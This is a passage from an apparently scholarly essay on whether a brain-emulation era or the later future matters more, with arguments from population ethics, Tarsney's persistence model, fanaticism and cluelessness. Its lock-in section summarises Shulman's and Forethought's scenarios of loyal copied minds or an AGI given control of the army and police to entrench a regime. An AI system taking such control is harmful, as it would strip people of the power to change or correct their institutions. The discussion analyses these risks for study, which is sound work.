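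Under hedonism, judging whether emulated lives would be worth living requires evidence about how the work feels. *Superintelligence 18* lists Bostrom's considerations, which include selection for people who like work, the absence of injury, and whether happiness helps anyone work harder. Competition would favour happy workers if it does, but would give employers no reason to prefer happiness if fear or emotional flatness works as well.

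Under objective-list theories, long careers and short tasks differ in value. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hurka and Tasioulas's account, in which the best achievements come from difficult goals and plans with many levels of sub-plans. An emulated programmer who spent a subjective lifetime building one software system would do very well by this standard, but a spur that checked a few lines of the code would take part in almost none of the plan.

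If workers are free to refuse work, keep their minds largely unaltered and are paid above their own minimum, w_e seems more likely than not to be positive. Selecting people who enjoy demanding work would then raise actual welfare, even if it raised workers' opinions of their lives more. Emulation doesn't guarantee these conditions, which depend on law and bargaining power.

### Later minds with more capacity for welfare

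Human psychology also limits how good or bad an emulated life can be. Hanson expects nearly all emulations to stay near the range of human variation, so w_e is unlikely to be thousands of times higher than the welfare of a happy person today. Shulman and Bostrom argue that minds designed from scratch could have much higher welfare than emulations.

On a hedonist view, designers could improve emulated lives by first removing the mechanisms that limit pleasure. Hunger regulates how much people enjoy food, and boredom reduces the enjoyment of anything repeated. Designers might also make pleasures more intense. Shulman and Bostrom note that an animal can lose all its future chances to reproduce by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal or sexual encounter offers a comparable gain. Evolution may therefore have produced pains more intense than any pleasure. An engineered mind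 could have pleasures as intense as the worst human pains, or perhaps states outside the human range.

Desire theories allow an easier route: creating minds with desires that are trivial to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom's examples are a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist and a wish for somebody to press a red button once. Stronger desires are harder to interpret. In standard decision theory, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a thousand changes none of its choices, so choices alone can't show that one mind wants something a thousand times more than another. Comparing the strength of their desires requires another measure, such as emotion or psychological complexity.

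On an objective-list theory, later minds could have greater knowledge, near-perfect moral conduct, and more friendships that are deeper and last longer. They could also pursue difficult projects without losing motivation.

The best size for a mind is another open question. Suppose that a mind costing C units of resources has welfare proportional to C^a. A fixed budget B pays for B/C such minds, so total welfare is proportional to

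(B/C) × C^a = B × C^(a−1)

Total welfare is highest with huge numbers of tiny minds if a is less than 1, and with a few enormous minds if a is greater than 1. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the best use of resources. A count of human life-equivalents may be a poor guide to the value of the later future, because a small population of very large minds could contain more welfare than a large population of small ones.

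Greater capacity for welfare hardly affects the comparison when the later future already contains 10^30 lives. Making each of those lives a thousand times better than an emulated life raises the later future's advantage from 10^17 to 10^20. Greater capacity could decide the comparison if the later future were much smaller. For example, if w_e is 1 and w_f is 1,000, then 10^10 later life-equivalents are worth as much as the benchmark's 10^13.

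### Later minds with less welfare, or none

The same civilisation could have a much lower w_f. Hanson expects people to become poor again eventually, as competition removes behaviour that doesn't help them survive and multiply. If poverty caused by competition is what makes emulated lives bad, later lives may be bad for the same reason. Evidence that w_e is negative would then also be evidence for a lower w_f, and a miserable emulation era might not lead to a happy later one.

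Later minds might also have no welfare at all. *Superintelligence 18* summarises Bostrom's concern that artificial minds may be more economically competitive without consciousness, so competition could fill the Earth with advanced machines and leave nobody to benefit from them. Alexander similarly imagines automated companies that mine, build and trade only to supply other automated companies. If w_f were zero, n_f would not matter, and almost all welfare from the start of the emulation era onwards would occur within that era, provided its lives were good.

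A future of mostly good lives could still have a negative total. If ordinary later lives have a welfare of 1 and the worst have −1,000, the total is negative when more than one life in 1,001 is of the worst kind. Shulman and Bostrom's arguments about intense pleasure do not rule this out, because engineered minds might also suffer more than any human can.

The table below combines the benchmark's 10^13 life-equivalents with 10^30 later ones.

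| w_e | w_f | Welfare in the era | Later welfare | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10^−17 | −10^13 | 10^13 | 0 |
| −1 | 10^−16 | −10^13 | 10^14 | 9 × 10^13 |
| 1 | 0 | 10^13 | 0 | 10^13 |
| 1 | −10^−16 | 10^13 | −10^14 | −9 × 10^13 |

If every emulated life has a welfare of −1, any later average above 10^−17 makes up for the whole era. An average that small is far too close to zero to measure, and an equally small negative average would cancel an era of good lives. Once the era is over, its welfare is fixed, so the total view favours continuing civilisation if w_f is positive and stopping if it is negative, however good or bad the era was.

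Nobody knows w_f, so the decision depends on its expected value, which can be negative even when a good future is likely. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that w_f is 1 and a 10 percent chance that it is −10. Its expected value is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so 10^30 lives have an expected value of −10^29. Halving the chance of the bad outcome raises the expected value of w_f to 0.45. Shulman and Bostrom think that any policy acceptable to both humans and digital minds should include measures against superhumanly bad lives, even if they disadvantage humans somewhat, because humanity can thrive without creating such lives.

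## How far choices in the emulation era change the later future

Premise 4 needs very little influence if the later future is large. Suppose a reform raised the welfare of every life in the benchmark era by 0.1, where an ordinary good life has a welfare of 1. The reform would be worth 0.1 × 10^13 = 10^12 good lives. A policy that did nothing for emulations but raised the chance of a later future with 10^30 good lives by Δp would be worth the same if

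Δp × 10^30 = 10^12

Δp is then 10^−18, about the chance that a fair coin lands heads sixty times in a row. The threshold rises to 0.01 percent if the later future holds only 10^16 lives, and to 1 percent if it holds 10^14.

Suppose that all the emulations, working together on nothing else, could raise the chance of the larger future by one percentage point, and that every hour of work helped equally. A share of 10^−16 of their work would then reach the threshold. The benchmark contains 10^15 subjective years, so that share is a tenth of a subjective year, or about five weeks of one emulation's work. That much work would be worth as much as the reform for all trillion emulations. This is hard to believe, partly because the effect of those five weeks would have to last for billions of years.

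### Tarsney's model of persistence

Tarsney models this problem in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023). He compares two ways to spend a million dollars. Health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing catastrophes would slightly raise the chance that a civilisation still exists in a thousand years, which is when the far future begins in his model.

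If the research succeeds, its effect lasts until some event makes it irrelevant whether anybody paid for the research. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the research saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another species or an alien civilisation might eventually have taken its place.

Let r be the average number of cancelling events per year. The chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). If the research raises the chance of survival by p, and v(t) is the value a civilisation would produce per year at time t, the expected value of the research is

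p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

where the integral adds up all the years of the far future. If v is constant and the future is long, this comes to p × v / r, so a difference made now lasts 1/r years on average. The rate r works like an economist's discount rate, but it reflects the chance that the action has stopped mattering, and later lives keep their full weight.

Tarsney deliberately sets p very low. He assumes that everyone working on survival for a thousand years would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, and that a million dollars buys two trillionths of that work, which makes p equal to 2 × 10^−14. The table shows the value of the research as a multiple of that of the health programmes. One column assumes that people stay on Earth and produce as much welfare as they do now. The other assumes that they also settle other stars, spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, with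 an average of 300 million people per star.

| One cancelling event every | Earth only | With other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 100 million years | 1.2 | 4.5 × 10^11 |

With settlement, the research is worth more than the health programmes if cancelling events come less often than about once every 7,400 years. On Earth alone, they must come less often than once every 83 million years. Settlement makes a difference because the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time. Over much of the range, the research becomes 10,000 times as valuable if cancelling events are ten times rarer. If the frontier moved 20 times more slowly, as Thorstad suggests, the break-even point would be about one event every 70,000 years.

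The same formula applies to the emulation era. The next table shows how much a policy would have to raise the chance of surviving the era to be worth as much as the reform, if the later civilisation reaches full size at once.

| One cancelling event every | Ten billion people on Earth | Benchmark computing power, kept running | 10^30 lives over 2.5 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | Impossible | 0.1% | 2.5 × 10^−11 |
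| 10,000 years | 100% | 0.001% | 2.5 × 10^−13 |
| 1 million years | 1% | 0.00001% | 2.5 × 10^−15 |

Events that cancel a choice's effects can therefore raise the original threshold of 10^−18 by a factor of millions and still leave it tiny. But if the later future consists of ten billion people on Earth, the reform is usually the better choice.

The rate also depends on the kind of change someone is trying to make. Tarsney expects changes to institutions and values to be less persistent than survival, because later people can undo them or would have made the same changes anyway. In an emulation era, faster thought could make these changes fade even sooner in calendar time. If a government's founding values last 500 subjective years on average, they have about a 14 percent chance of lasting through one calendar year at 1,000 times human speed.

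### Survival and replacement

War or an accident could end civilisation during the era. But the loss of biological humans alone would not reduce n_f to zero, because emulations could carry on without them. It would fall to zero only if the emulations were also lost and nobody else ever took their place.

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) questions whether even human extinction would leave that gap. If most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If no species did, he puts the chance of aliens settling this part of the universe at around 50 percent. If these replacements would be as good as humanity on average, preventing extinction is worth only about a quarter as much as a calculation that ignores them suggests. A factor of four hardly matters beside 10^18, but the case for preventing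 extinction now depends partly on how good the replacements would be, not only on whether w_f is positive.

A policy can also raise w_f without changing the chance of survival. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) illustrates how large the gains from this may be. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10 percent of the value of the best feasible future. Removing all the risk would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent of that best value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 percent would add as much as removing all the risk.

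These figures measure the potential gain, not how hard it would be to achieve. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against prioritizing improvements to surviving futures is that it is uncertain whether people can improve them. For the emulation era, that depends on whether anyone could make its values and institutions last.

### Copies that keep their values

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes groups of related copies whose members are willing to die for the group's shared aims. An operator could make every spur (a copy that does one short task and is then deleted) from an emulation saved when it was rested and working at its best. This might make the emulation several times as productive, so in a competitive market such groups could outbid workers who cared more about their own survival.

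The same procedure would preserve values. An operator could test a saved emulation's loyalties, make any number of copies, and replace each one before experience changed those loyalties. Shulman suggests that a government could staff its army, police and civil service this way, perhaps with one loyal copy watching each of the other residents. It could use the copies to protect a liberal constitution or to impose a permanent dictatorship.

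Rival governments might also use copies to keep promises to each other. In Shulman's scheme, inspection teams would include copies loyal to each side and could send only short, public messages. Operators would regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state to stop them from carrying away military secrets. Several powers could form a single world order by extending such agreements.

Later work on lock-in makes similar points about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people in all areas. In *AGI and Lock-in*, as quoted by Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman call a feature of society locked in once its long-run outcome, previously notably uncertain, becomes much less uncertain. The feature need not stay the same. A society might be locked into a repeating cycle, or into one of a few possible outcomes.

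Forethought summarises how a dominant power could use AGI to preserve a constitution. The power would train a system to enforce the constitution, give it control of the army and police, and store copies of it in several places. As the system's successors learned and changed, they could reload the original to check that they still followed its goals. In an emulation era, a dominant power could similarly restart saved copies of the founders themselves whenever a dispute arose.

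One objection is that nobody in the past has controlled the distant future, despite many attempts. Forethought replies that past rulers died, could not choose the next generation's values, and could not build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes. New technology might remove all these limits. The essay compares history to a roulette wheel, whose ball moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. MacAskill thinks events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, about the value of the future, mostly through changes other than extinction or an AI takeover.

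Even a short emulation era could have lasting effects, because a regime that entrenches itself for a short period can use that time to entrench itself for longer. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government in power for two calendar years could have 2,000 subjective years to improve its methods of keeping power. Opponents running at the same speed would have just as long to find ways around them.

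### Competition and early differences

Hanson rejects much of Shulman's argument in his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He points out that both evolution and human organisations produce shared values on small scales but rarely on large ones. A team, for example, can be very loyal, much more so than a nation or a species. Parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, which may change their values, and finding and correcting the differences may take considerable resources.

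He also thinks constantly replacing emulations with new copies of one saved mind would slow innovation. Copies doing different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them, so a mind that does every job fairly well might do each one worse than a specialist. Property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits of shared values. Even an emulation with no devotion to a larger group could agree before copying that each copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for hardware.

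Without widely shared values, competition would continue and could erase whatever the era's governments had tried to preserve. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) describes futures in which unrestrained evolution keeps producing complex organisation while gradually eliminating what people value. In Shulman's example, if a change to emulation software raised productivity but risked altering the worker's values, any group that refused it might no longer earn enough to survive. Settlers in space might similarly evolve to spend nearly all their resources on spreading faster and almost nothing on good lives. Every version of the emulation era would then lead to about the same w_f.

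Hanson's argument works best when several groups compete, since a group that keeps returning to old copies would fall behind groups that learn. A world government would have no rivals to overtake it, so its copies could be inefficient and still stay in power. The long-run effect of the era may therefore depend less on which values its groups hold than on whether anybody restrains competition. Shulman expects such restraint to become infeasible once settlers have dispersed through space. If so, the effects of failing to restrain competition before then could last a very long time.

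### Resources and precedents

Some early differences might last even without a world government. *Persistent Path-Dependence* mentions that defence might become permanently easier than attack, and *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a summary of the argument on LessWrong, applies this to space. If a star system is easy to defend, its first owners could keep it indefinitely. They might trade or give some systems away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. Ownership of hardware and launch sites during an emulation era could therefore matter long after the market for emulated labour had ended.

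Changing who owns a star system is less useful for raising later welfare, because it changes w_f only if the new owner would treat the inhabitants differently or support more of them. Competition might also push all owners towards similar behaviour, although owners with a secure defence could survive without being efficient.

The era could also set legal precedents for digital minds. Its courts would have to decide whether a copy inherits its original's contracts, whether an employer may delete a spur that wants to continue, and who may hold an archived mind. MacAskill lists the rights of digital beings among the decisions that could shape the world after AGI. If most later lives are digital, employment law written for emulations could eventually apply to nearly everyone.

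The possible gain is enormous even if such a rule probably won't last. Suppose a rule has a one-in-a-million chance of lasting throughout a future of 10^30 lives, and would raise average welfare in that future by 0.001 of a good life if it did. Its expected value is 10^−6 × 0.001 × 10^30, or 10^21 good lives. This assumes that the rule would help, but one designed around human psychology could suit emulations and be harmful or useless for minds of another kind.

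### Tiny chances of enormous value

Maximising expected value often means choosing actions that will almost certainly fail. Suppose one policy is certain to achieve the reform worth 10^12 lives, while another has a 10^−17 chance of producing a future with 10^30 lives and otherwise does nothing. The second policy has an expected value of 10^13 lives, ten times that of the first. Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean the willingness to give up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one.

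Tarsney's results can depend on such unlikely possibilities. He replaces his single guesses with minimum probabilities that he considers cautious, including a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles other stars and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that cancelling events come no more than once every million years. With these two probabilities alone, the research is worth 47 times as much as the health programmes. If he adds a one-in-a-million chance that settlers build star-powered computers full of happy minds, the multiple rises to more than 10^11. Most of the research's estimated value then comes from possibilities that he thinks will probably not happen, and all of it depends on a 2 × 10^−14 chance that the research affects survival at all.

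One response is to ignore chances below some cut-off, such as one in ten billion. But imagine a trillion emulations, each able to check a different part of a critical system, where exactly one part contains a fault that will end civilisation unless it is found. Each emulation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing the disaster. If they all ignore chances that small, nobody checks anything and the disaster is certain.

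Refusing long shots can also conflict with reasonable judgements about smaller gambles. Suppose someone can exchange a certain gain of 10^12 lives for a 99 percent chance of a gain 1,000 times as large. Most people who care about the total would accept, and would accept again if the next offer multiplied the gain by 1,000 and the chance by 0.99. After about 4,100 such exchanges, the chance falls to 10^−18. Nobody will face this series of choices, because the gains soon exceed anything the universe could hold. But someone who prefers the original gain to the last gamble must reject at least one exchange, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

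Tarsney takes a position between these two. In other work he argues that when the value outside a person's control is very uncertain, even someone who rejects fanaticism must sometimes choose the long shot. He considers his own example borderline on this view.

The threshold of 10^−18 is the smallest effect that would match the reform, not an estimate of what a policy could achieve. Whether a choice in the emulation era relies on a tiny chance depends largely on who makes it. A government that could reduce the risk of a war by one percentage point would not be relying on a tiny chance, but an operator with a thousand emulations might be, unless many others made the same decision and their effects added up.

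### When nobody knows the direction of an effect

A large expected benefit also requires some reason to think that an action will help more than it harms. Cluelessness is the problem of having no such reason. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* traces this problem to G. E. Moore, who wrote in 1903 that nobody making a rational choice would rely on forecasts more than a few centuries ahead.

Tarsney thinks ignorance is a bigger obstacle than lack of power. Somebody who knew the exact chances of every action's possible results could write instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow the instructions. Real forecasters know much less. The political scientist Philip Tetlock reported that the accuracy of experts' predictions declined towards chance over about five years, though Tarsney notes that they still did better than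 chance. No comparable record exists for forecasts of more than a century. At 1,000 times human speed, five subjective years take less than two days, so if the pace of events depends on the pace of thought, politics in the era might become unpredictable within a week.

It can be hard to judge whether a choice would make the later future better or worse. A legal right to refuse deletion, for example, might lead to better protection for later digital minds, but it might also slow the countries that adopted it and leave a harsher rival in control. If either outcome would change w_f by 10^−10, 10^20 good lives are at stake in each case.

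Someone who gives the good outcome a 53 percent chance and the bad one 47 percent should expect a gain of 0.06 × 10^20, or 6 × 10^18, lives. This is 94 percent less than if the good outcome were certain, but still far more than 10^12. However, if the evidence supports any probability of the good outcome between 47 and 53 percent, the expected effect could be anywhere from a loss of 6 × 10^18 lives to an equal gain. A larger later future widens this range without helping to determine which end is right.

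In such a case, the person might consider only the effects whose direction is clear, which would make the welfare of the emulations decisive again. This is a sensible practical rule, but the total view doesn't justify it, because not knowing an effect's direction doesn't make the effect zero. MacAskill reports that many people working to prevent astronomical amounts of suffering have concluded that they are clueless. The same problem applies to preventing extinction, since its long-run value depends on what would have replaced humanity.

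### Tomasik's argument from simulations

The case for long-run effects also assumes that the people choosing are at the beginning of a long future. Later civilisations might run detailed simulations of their own past, or of the early history of other civilisations. If they run many, most people who seem to live at the beginning are in simulations, and most of those simulations probably stop before the long future starts. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, argues that this makes near-term help more important. A person's simulated copies make the same choices, so near-term help is repeated many times, whereas an attempt to influence the distant future matters only for the copies whose world lasts that long.

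His argument resembles an earlier one by Hanson, who suggested that the more lives somebody claims to control, the less likely the claim is to be true, because in a world of N people very few can have sole control over all the others. This "leverage penalty" could stop huge numbers from determining every choice, but the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that it might also require people to disbelieve in their own influence however much evidence they had. Tomasik gets a similar effect by counting copies.

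Let E be the amount of experience in the near term and N the amount in the later future. F is the share of N that consists of simulated planets whose inhabitants seem to be about to settle space. D is a discount for the difficulty of influencing distant events, and T measures how much more it matters to influence a year of later experience, for example because later minds have more intense feelings. For every real planet there is then F × N of simulated experience, so the chance of being on the real one is E / (E + F × N). The ratio of long-term to short-term impact is

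L/S = T × D / (E/N + F)

Without simulations, F is zero and the ratio grows with N. If F is much larger than E/N, the ratio is close to T × D / F, which doesn't depend on N, because a future with more lives also contains proportionally more simulations of the past.

Tomasik uses rough values of 10^4 for T, 10^−3 for D and 10^−6 for F, which make long-term work 10^7 times as important as short-term help. If there were no simulations, the same T and D would give a ratio of 10^18, with the benchmark as E and 10^30 lives as N. The argument therefore lowers the ratio by a factor of 10^11, but long-term work remains more important. If the chance that such simulations exist is only 1 percent, the ratio is about 10^9.

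Short-term help can come out ahead only if T × D is less than about 1, because F, as a share, cannot exceed 1. For example, it would come out ahead if later experience were no more intense or controllable than present experience, so that T was 1, and if these simulations made up more than a thousandth of later experience. An emulation era might be especially easy to simulate, because it would leave archives of minds that someone could run again. But short-term help gains this extra weight only if the simulated people are conscious, the simulations last long enough for the help to reach them, and repeated experiences keep most of their value.

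### Good treatment as a long-term policy

Treating emulations well would benefit them immediately, whether or not the effects last. It would also give later societies a working example of laws that protect digital minds. If we are clueless about whether the long-run effects of most policies are good or bad, better treatment at least bears directly on the welfare of the kind of minds that may populate the later future. Simulations would strengthen the case by multiplying the immediate benefit.

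But treating emulations well could also conflict with securing a good later future. Shulman suggests shaping the character of early emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation, so that the groups that gain power have better values. The same methods could harm many emulations. In his account, operators would improve workers by trying different kinds of education on thousands or millions of copies, keeping the best and deleting the rest. He expects most experimental changes to the software to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill.

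Laws that protect emulations could also reduce a country's influence. Suppose one country's economy doubles every month, while another's takes 10 percent longer to double because its laws limit how employers use emulations. If they start at the same size, the second economy will be less than half as large as the first after a year, and less than a quarter as large after two. If the larger economy then determines the rules for the later future, a law that made emulated lives better could lead to worse lives afterwards. An enforceable treaty would avoid this by slowing both countries equally, and each might check the other's compliance through joint inspection teams like those Shulman describes.

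Rules that last a long time are an advantage only if they are good. A legislature in the emulation era would know a lot about minds copied from humans but very little about the digital minds that might come later. MacAskill lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. A treaty could guarantee emulations rest and a right to refuse work for the length of the era, and require its members to renegotiate before applying the same terms to other kinds of mind.

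## What other theories of population value say

On the total view, the later future outweighs the emulation era because enough lives can outweigh anything. The best-known objection to the total view is that it therefore implies what Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion in 1984: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living.

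An emulation era could come close to producing the larger population that Parfit imagined. If an ordinary good life has a welfare of 1, ten billion people with lives ten times as good have a total welfare of 10^11. The benchmark era contains 10^13 life-equivalents, so its total is higher if emulated lives have an average welfare above 0.01.

Low wages alone don't show that emulated lives would be only just worth living. But even if they were, the total view would rank the era above the ten billion wonderful lives.

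The larger population need not be people. Nebel's *Totalism without Repugnance* gives the example of a vast number of oysters or newborn infants whose short lives contain only mild pleasures. A later civilisation might fill its computers with minds like these if they produced the most welfare per unit of hardware. On the total view, 10^30 such lives with an average welfare of 10^−16 would outweigh a whole era of good emulated lives. Anyone who rejects the repugnant conclusion therefore has a reason to doubt the total view's comparison of the two periods.

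### The mere addition argument

Parfit disliked the conclusion that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, happy one, but he found a strong argument for it. Adding people whose lives are worth living to a happy population, without affecting anyone else, doesn't seem to make things worse. Then sharing welfare equally while raising the total seems to make things better. Repeating these steps leads from the happy population to the huge one.

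Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, gives a version in which the original people also gain from the addition:

| World | Original million people | Added 99 million | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 each | none | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | 101 each | 1 each | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | 3 each | 3 each | 300 million | 3 |

A+ seems better than A, because the original people are better off and the new people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because it has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. If both judgments are right and "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A. To avoid this result, a theory has to reject at least one of the two judgments or transitivity.

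Hanson's scenario resembles the move from A to A+. In a 2016 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan writes that biological humans would enjoy "immense prosperity" while a vast new population lives at subsistence level. If the new lives are even slightly good, everyone who exists in either outcome has a self-interested reason to prefer the one with emulations. Huemer argues that this should satisfy even people who think the newcomers' welfare doesn't count, because the original population gains anyway.

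Huemer supports transitivity with a money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original item and less money. He also suggests that world Z looks worse than it is for two reasons. People imagine living in each world and prefer the one where they would be happier, which ignores the number of lives. They are also bad at imagining large numbers.

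These explanations have persuaded some philosophers to stop using the repugnant conclusion to test theories. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021), 29 researchers agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, and that other properties of the theory might decide whether it is adequate. They also agree that the fact that many plausible principles support the conclusion is no reason to doubt ethics as a whole. As a group, they do not endorse the conclusion or the total view, and they disagree about why the conclusion should not be a test. Some think it is true, and others think "a life worth living" is too poorly defined for anyone to evaluate the conclusion.

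Another of their reasons is that the much larger population might never be possible, so theories that disagree about it could still agree in practice. This is less reassuring if someone could run a trillion minds in a few cities.

Hyde (2023), in *The Problem with Longtermism*, criticises MacAskill, one of the 29, for accepting the conclusion because its premises are "close to indisputable". Hyde replies that the argument is a paradox precisely because its premises are strong. That is fair, since a paradox can equally be a reason to give up a premise. Huemer makes a stronger case because he also explains why the intuition against Z might be mistaken. Parfit himself moved in this direction, writing in 2017 that nobody can justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible (quoted by Zuber and colleagues).

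Parfit (2016) proposes that each extra life worth living keeps adding value, without limit, but that enough lives of high quality are better than any number of lives that are, in certain ways, much less good. On this view, 10^30 barely good lives might never outweigh a good emulation era. If the later lives were of high quality and the emulated ones were not, the view would favor the later future more strongly than the total view does.

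### One choice for every theory

One example makes the other theories easier to compare. The benchmark era contains 10^13 life-equivalents with an average welfare of 1. There is a 50 percent chance of a later future with 10^30 lives and an average welfare of 2. A reform would raise the era's average welfare to 1.1. A safety policy would instead raise the chance of the later future by Δp and leave emulated lives unchanged.

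On the total view, the reform and the safety policy are equally good when Δp is 5 × 10^−19. This is half the earlier threshold because later lives are now twice as good. A theory removes the later future's dominance if it requires a large Δp, or if no Δp would be enough.

### The average view

On the average view, an outcome is better if average welfare is higher:

V = (n_e w_e + n_f w_f) / (n_e + n_f)

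If the later future is certain, the era's weight in this average is about 10^−17. The reform raises the average by 10^−18, while the same improvement to each later life raises it by 0.1. Improving later lives therefore does more good by the same factor as on the total view.

Mogensen makes the same point with smaller numbers. Suppose a trillion people will ever live, with a welfare of 10 each, and an illness will reduce the welfare of 1,000 of the first 100 billion to zero. Curing them would raise the overall average by less than the expected gain from a one-in-eight-million chance of making the remaining 900 billion lives one percent better.

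The average view gives a different answer if the later future might not happen. If civilisation ends with the era, the emulations are the whole population and the reform raises the average by the full 0.1. If the chance of that ending is 50 percent, the reform has an expected value of about 0.05. Survival raises the average from 1 to 2, so the safety policy is worth Δp, the amount by which it raises the chance of survival, and must raise that chance by five percentage points to match the reform. If later lives were only as good as emulated ones, survival would add nothing.

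### Everyone else who has ever lived

That calculation treats the two periods as the whole population of the universe. Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show what happens when the average also includes a large background population, meaning lives that no one's choices will change.

Suppose the background contains Z lives with an average welfare of c. Adding n lives with a welfare of w changes the overall average by

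n(w − c) / (Z + n)

When Z is much larger than n, this is close to n(w − c)/Z. The value of the new lives is then proportional to their number, as on the total view, but each life counts only by the amount its welfare exceeds c.

Tarsney and Thomas think the real background population is large. They estimate that at least 10^11 wild mammals were alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out, and that at least a tenth of them died each year. Over 66 million years, that makes more than 6 × 10^17 mammals. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10^20. The whole universe is also at least 100 times larger than the part humans could ever reach, so if civilisations are common, nearly all of them are beyond human influence.

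The table applies the average view to the choice between the reform and the safety policy, assuming the background's average welfare is zero.

| Background population | Size | Rise in the chance of survival that equals the reform |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 percentage points |
| Past mammals, weighted by lifespan and brain cells | 10^13 | 1.7 percentage points |
| Past mammals, counted equally | 10^17 | 1 in 400,000 |
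| Past vertebrates, counted equally | 10^20 | 1 in 400 million |
| A thousand civilisations as large as the later future | 10^33 | 5 × 10^−19 |

The last row matches the total view. Tarsney and Thomas find a similar pattern when comparing the present generation of 10^10 people with a later population of 10^17. With no background population, a small reduction in extinction risk is worth a loss of average present welfare about twice the size of the reduction. The loss can be 4,000 times the size of the reduction with their weighted estimate for past mammals, and 20 million times with 10^20 background lives. The weighted mammals change the result for the emulation era much less because that era contains a thousand times as many life-equivalents as there are people alive today.

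On the average view, prehistoric mammals could affect the value of human survival, which may seem absurd. Someone who accepts the view could avoid this by counting only people and animals whose lives are still to come, but Tarsney and Thomas show that this can lead two people with the same theory and the same information to a worse outcome. In their example, Alice first creates one person, who either has a welfare of 0 and dies before Bob chooses, or has a welfare of −1 and lives afterwards. Bob then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

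If Alice creates the first person, Bob ignores that life and chooses the single person at 6, so the average from Alice's point of view is 3. If she creates the miserable person instead, Bob chooses the three people at 5 to dilute the misery, and the average from her point of view is 3.5. She therefore creates the miserable person, although the average would be higher from both points of view if she had created the first person and Bob had still chosen the three.

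Background populations also weaken the average view's main attraction. If the background average is zero, adding enough lives barely worth living is better than adding a smaller number of wonderful ones, which is close to the repugnant conclusion. If the background average is positive, adding many slightly good lives can be worse than adding a few miserable ones, which is at least as hard to accept.

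The safety policy also depends on the background average being lower than later welfare. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that the average welfare of wild animals is close to zero, perhaps slightly below it, so adding good human lives would be an improvement. They think alien civilisations could have almost any average. If the alien average were 3, a later human future with an average of 2 would make the universe worse, in proportion to the size of that future.

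### Critical-level views

Critical-level views avoid the repugnant conclusion by raising the standard a new life has to meet. As Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, in *The structure of critical sets*, explain, the critical level is generally different from the zero level, which they call neutral. With a critical level of c,

V = n_e(w_e − c) + n_f(w_f − c)

Suppose the critical level c is 0.2. Emulated lives with an average welfare of 0.1 would be good for the emulations, but the era would contribute −10^12. The later future, with an average welfare of 2, would contribute 1.8 × 10^30, which far outweighs that loss. The reform keeps its full value because it doesn't change how many people exist, so the required Δp is almost the same as on the total view.

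On the total view, the later future is a gain if its average welfare is above zero. With this critical level, an average of 0.1 makes that future a loss of 10^29, so preventing it becomes enormously important.

A positive critical level also creates a problem as serious as the one it solves. With a critical level of 0.2, adding a billion tortured lives with a welfare of −100 changes total value by about −10^11. Adding 10^13 emulated lives with a welfare of 0.1 changes it by −10^12, which is about ten times worse, even though every emulation is glad to be alive. Philosophers call this kind of result the sadistic conclusion.

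Spurs make it important whether a critical level applies to each life or to each subjective year. Suppose each spur counts as a separate life and lives for one subjective hour. The benchmark's 10^15 subjective years then contain about 9 × 10^18 lives, and a critical level of 0.2 per life subtracts almost 2 × 10^18 from a total that would otherwise be 10^13. Setting the critical level per subjective year avoids this, but then the theory no longer evaluates whole lives. The total view doesn't have this problem, because dividing the same welfare among more lives doesn't change the sum.

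### Diminishing value and equality

Some theories combine totals and averages. On a variable-value view, a larger population is better when average welfare is positive, but each extra life adds less than the one before. One simple formula is

V = average welfare × NK/(N + K)

where N is the size of the population and K is the highest value the second factor can approach. If K is 10^11, the benchmark era already reaches 99 percent of this limit, and the later future matters mainly because its lives are better. The safety policy would have to raise the chance of survival by about five percentage points, almost the same as on the average view. If K is 10^30, the required rise is below 10^−18.

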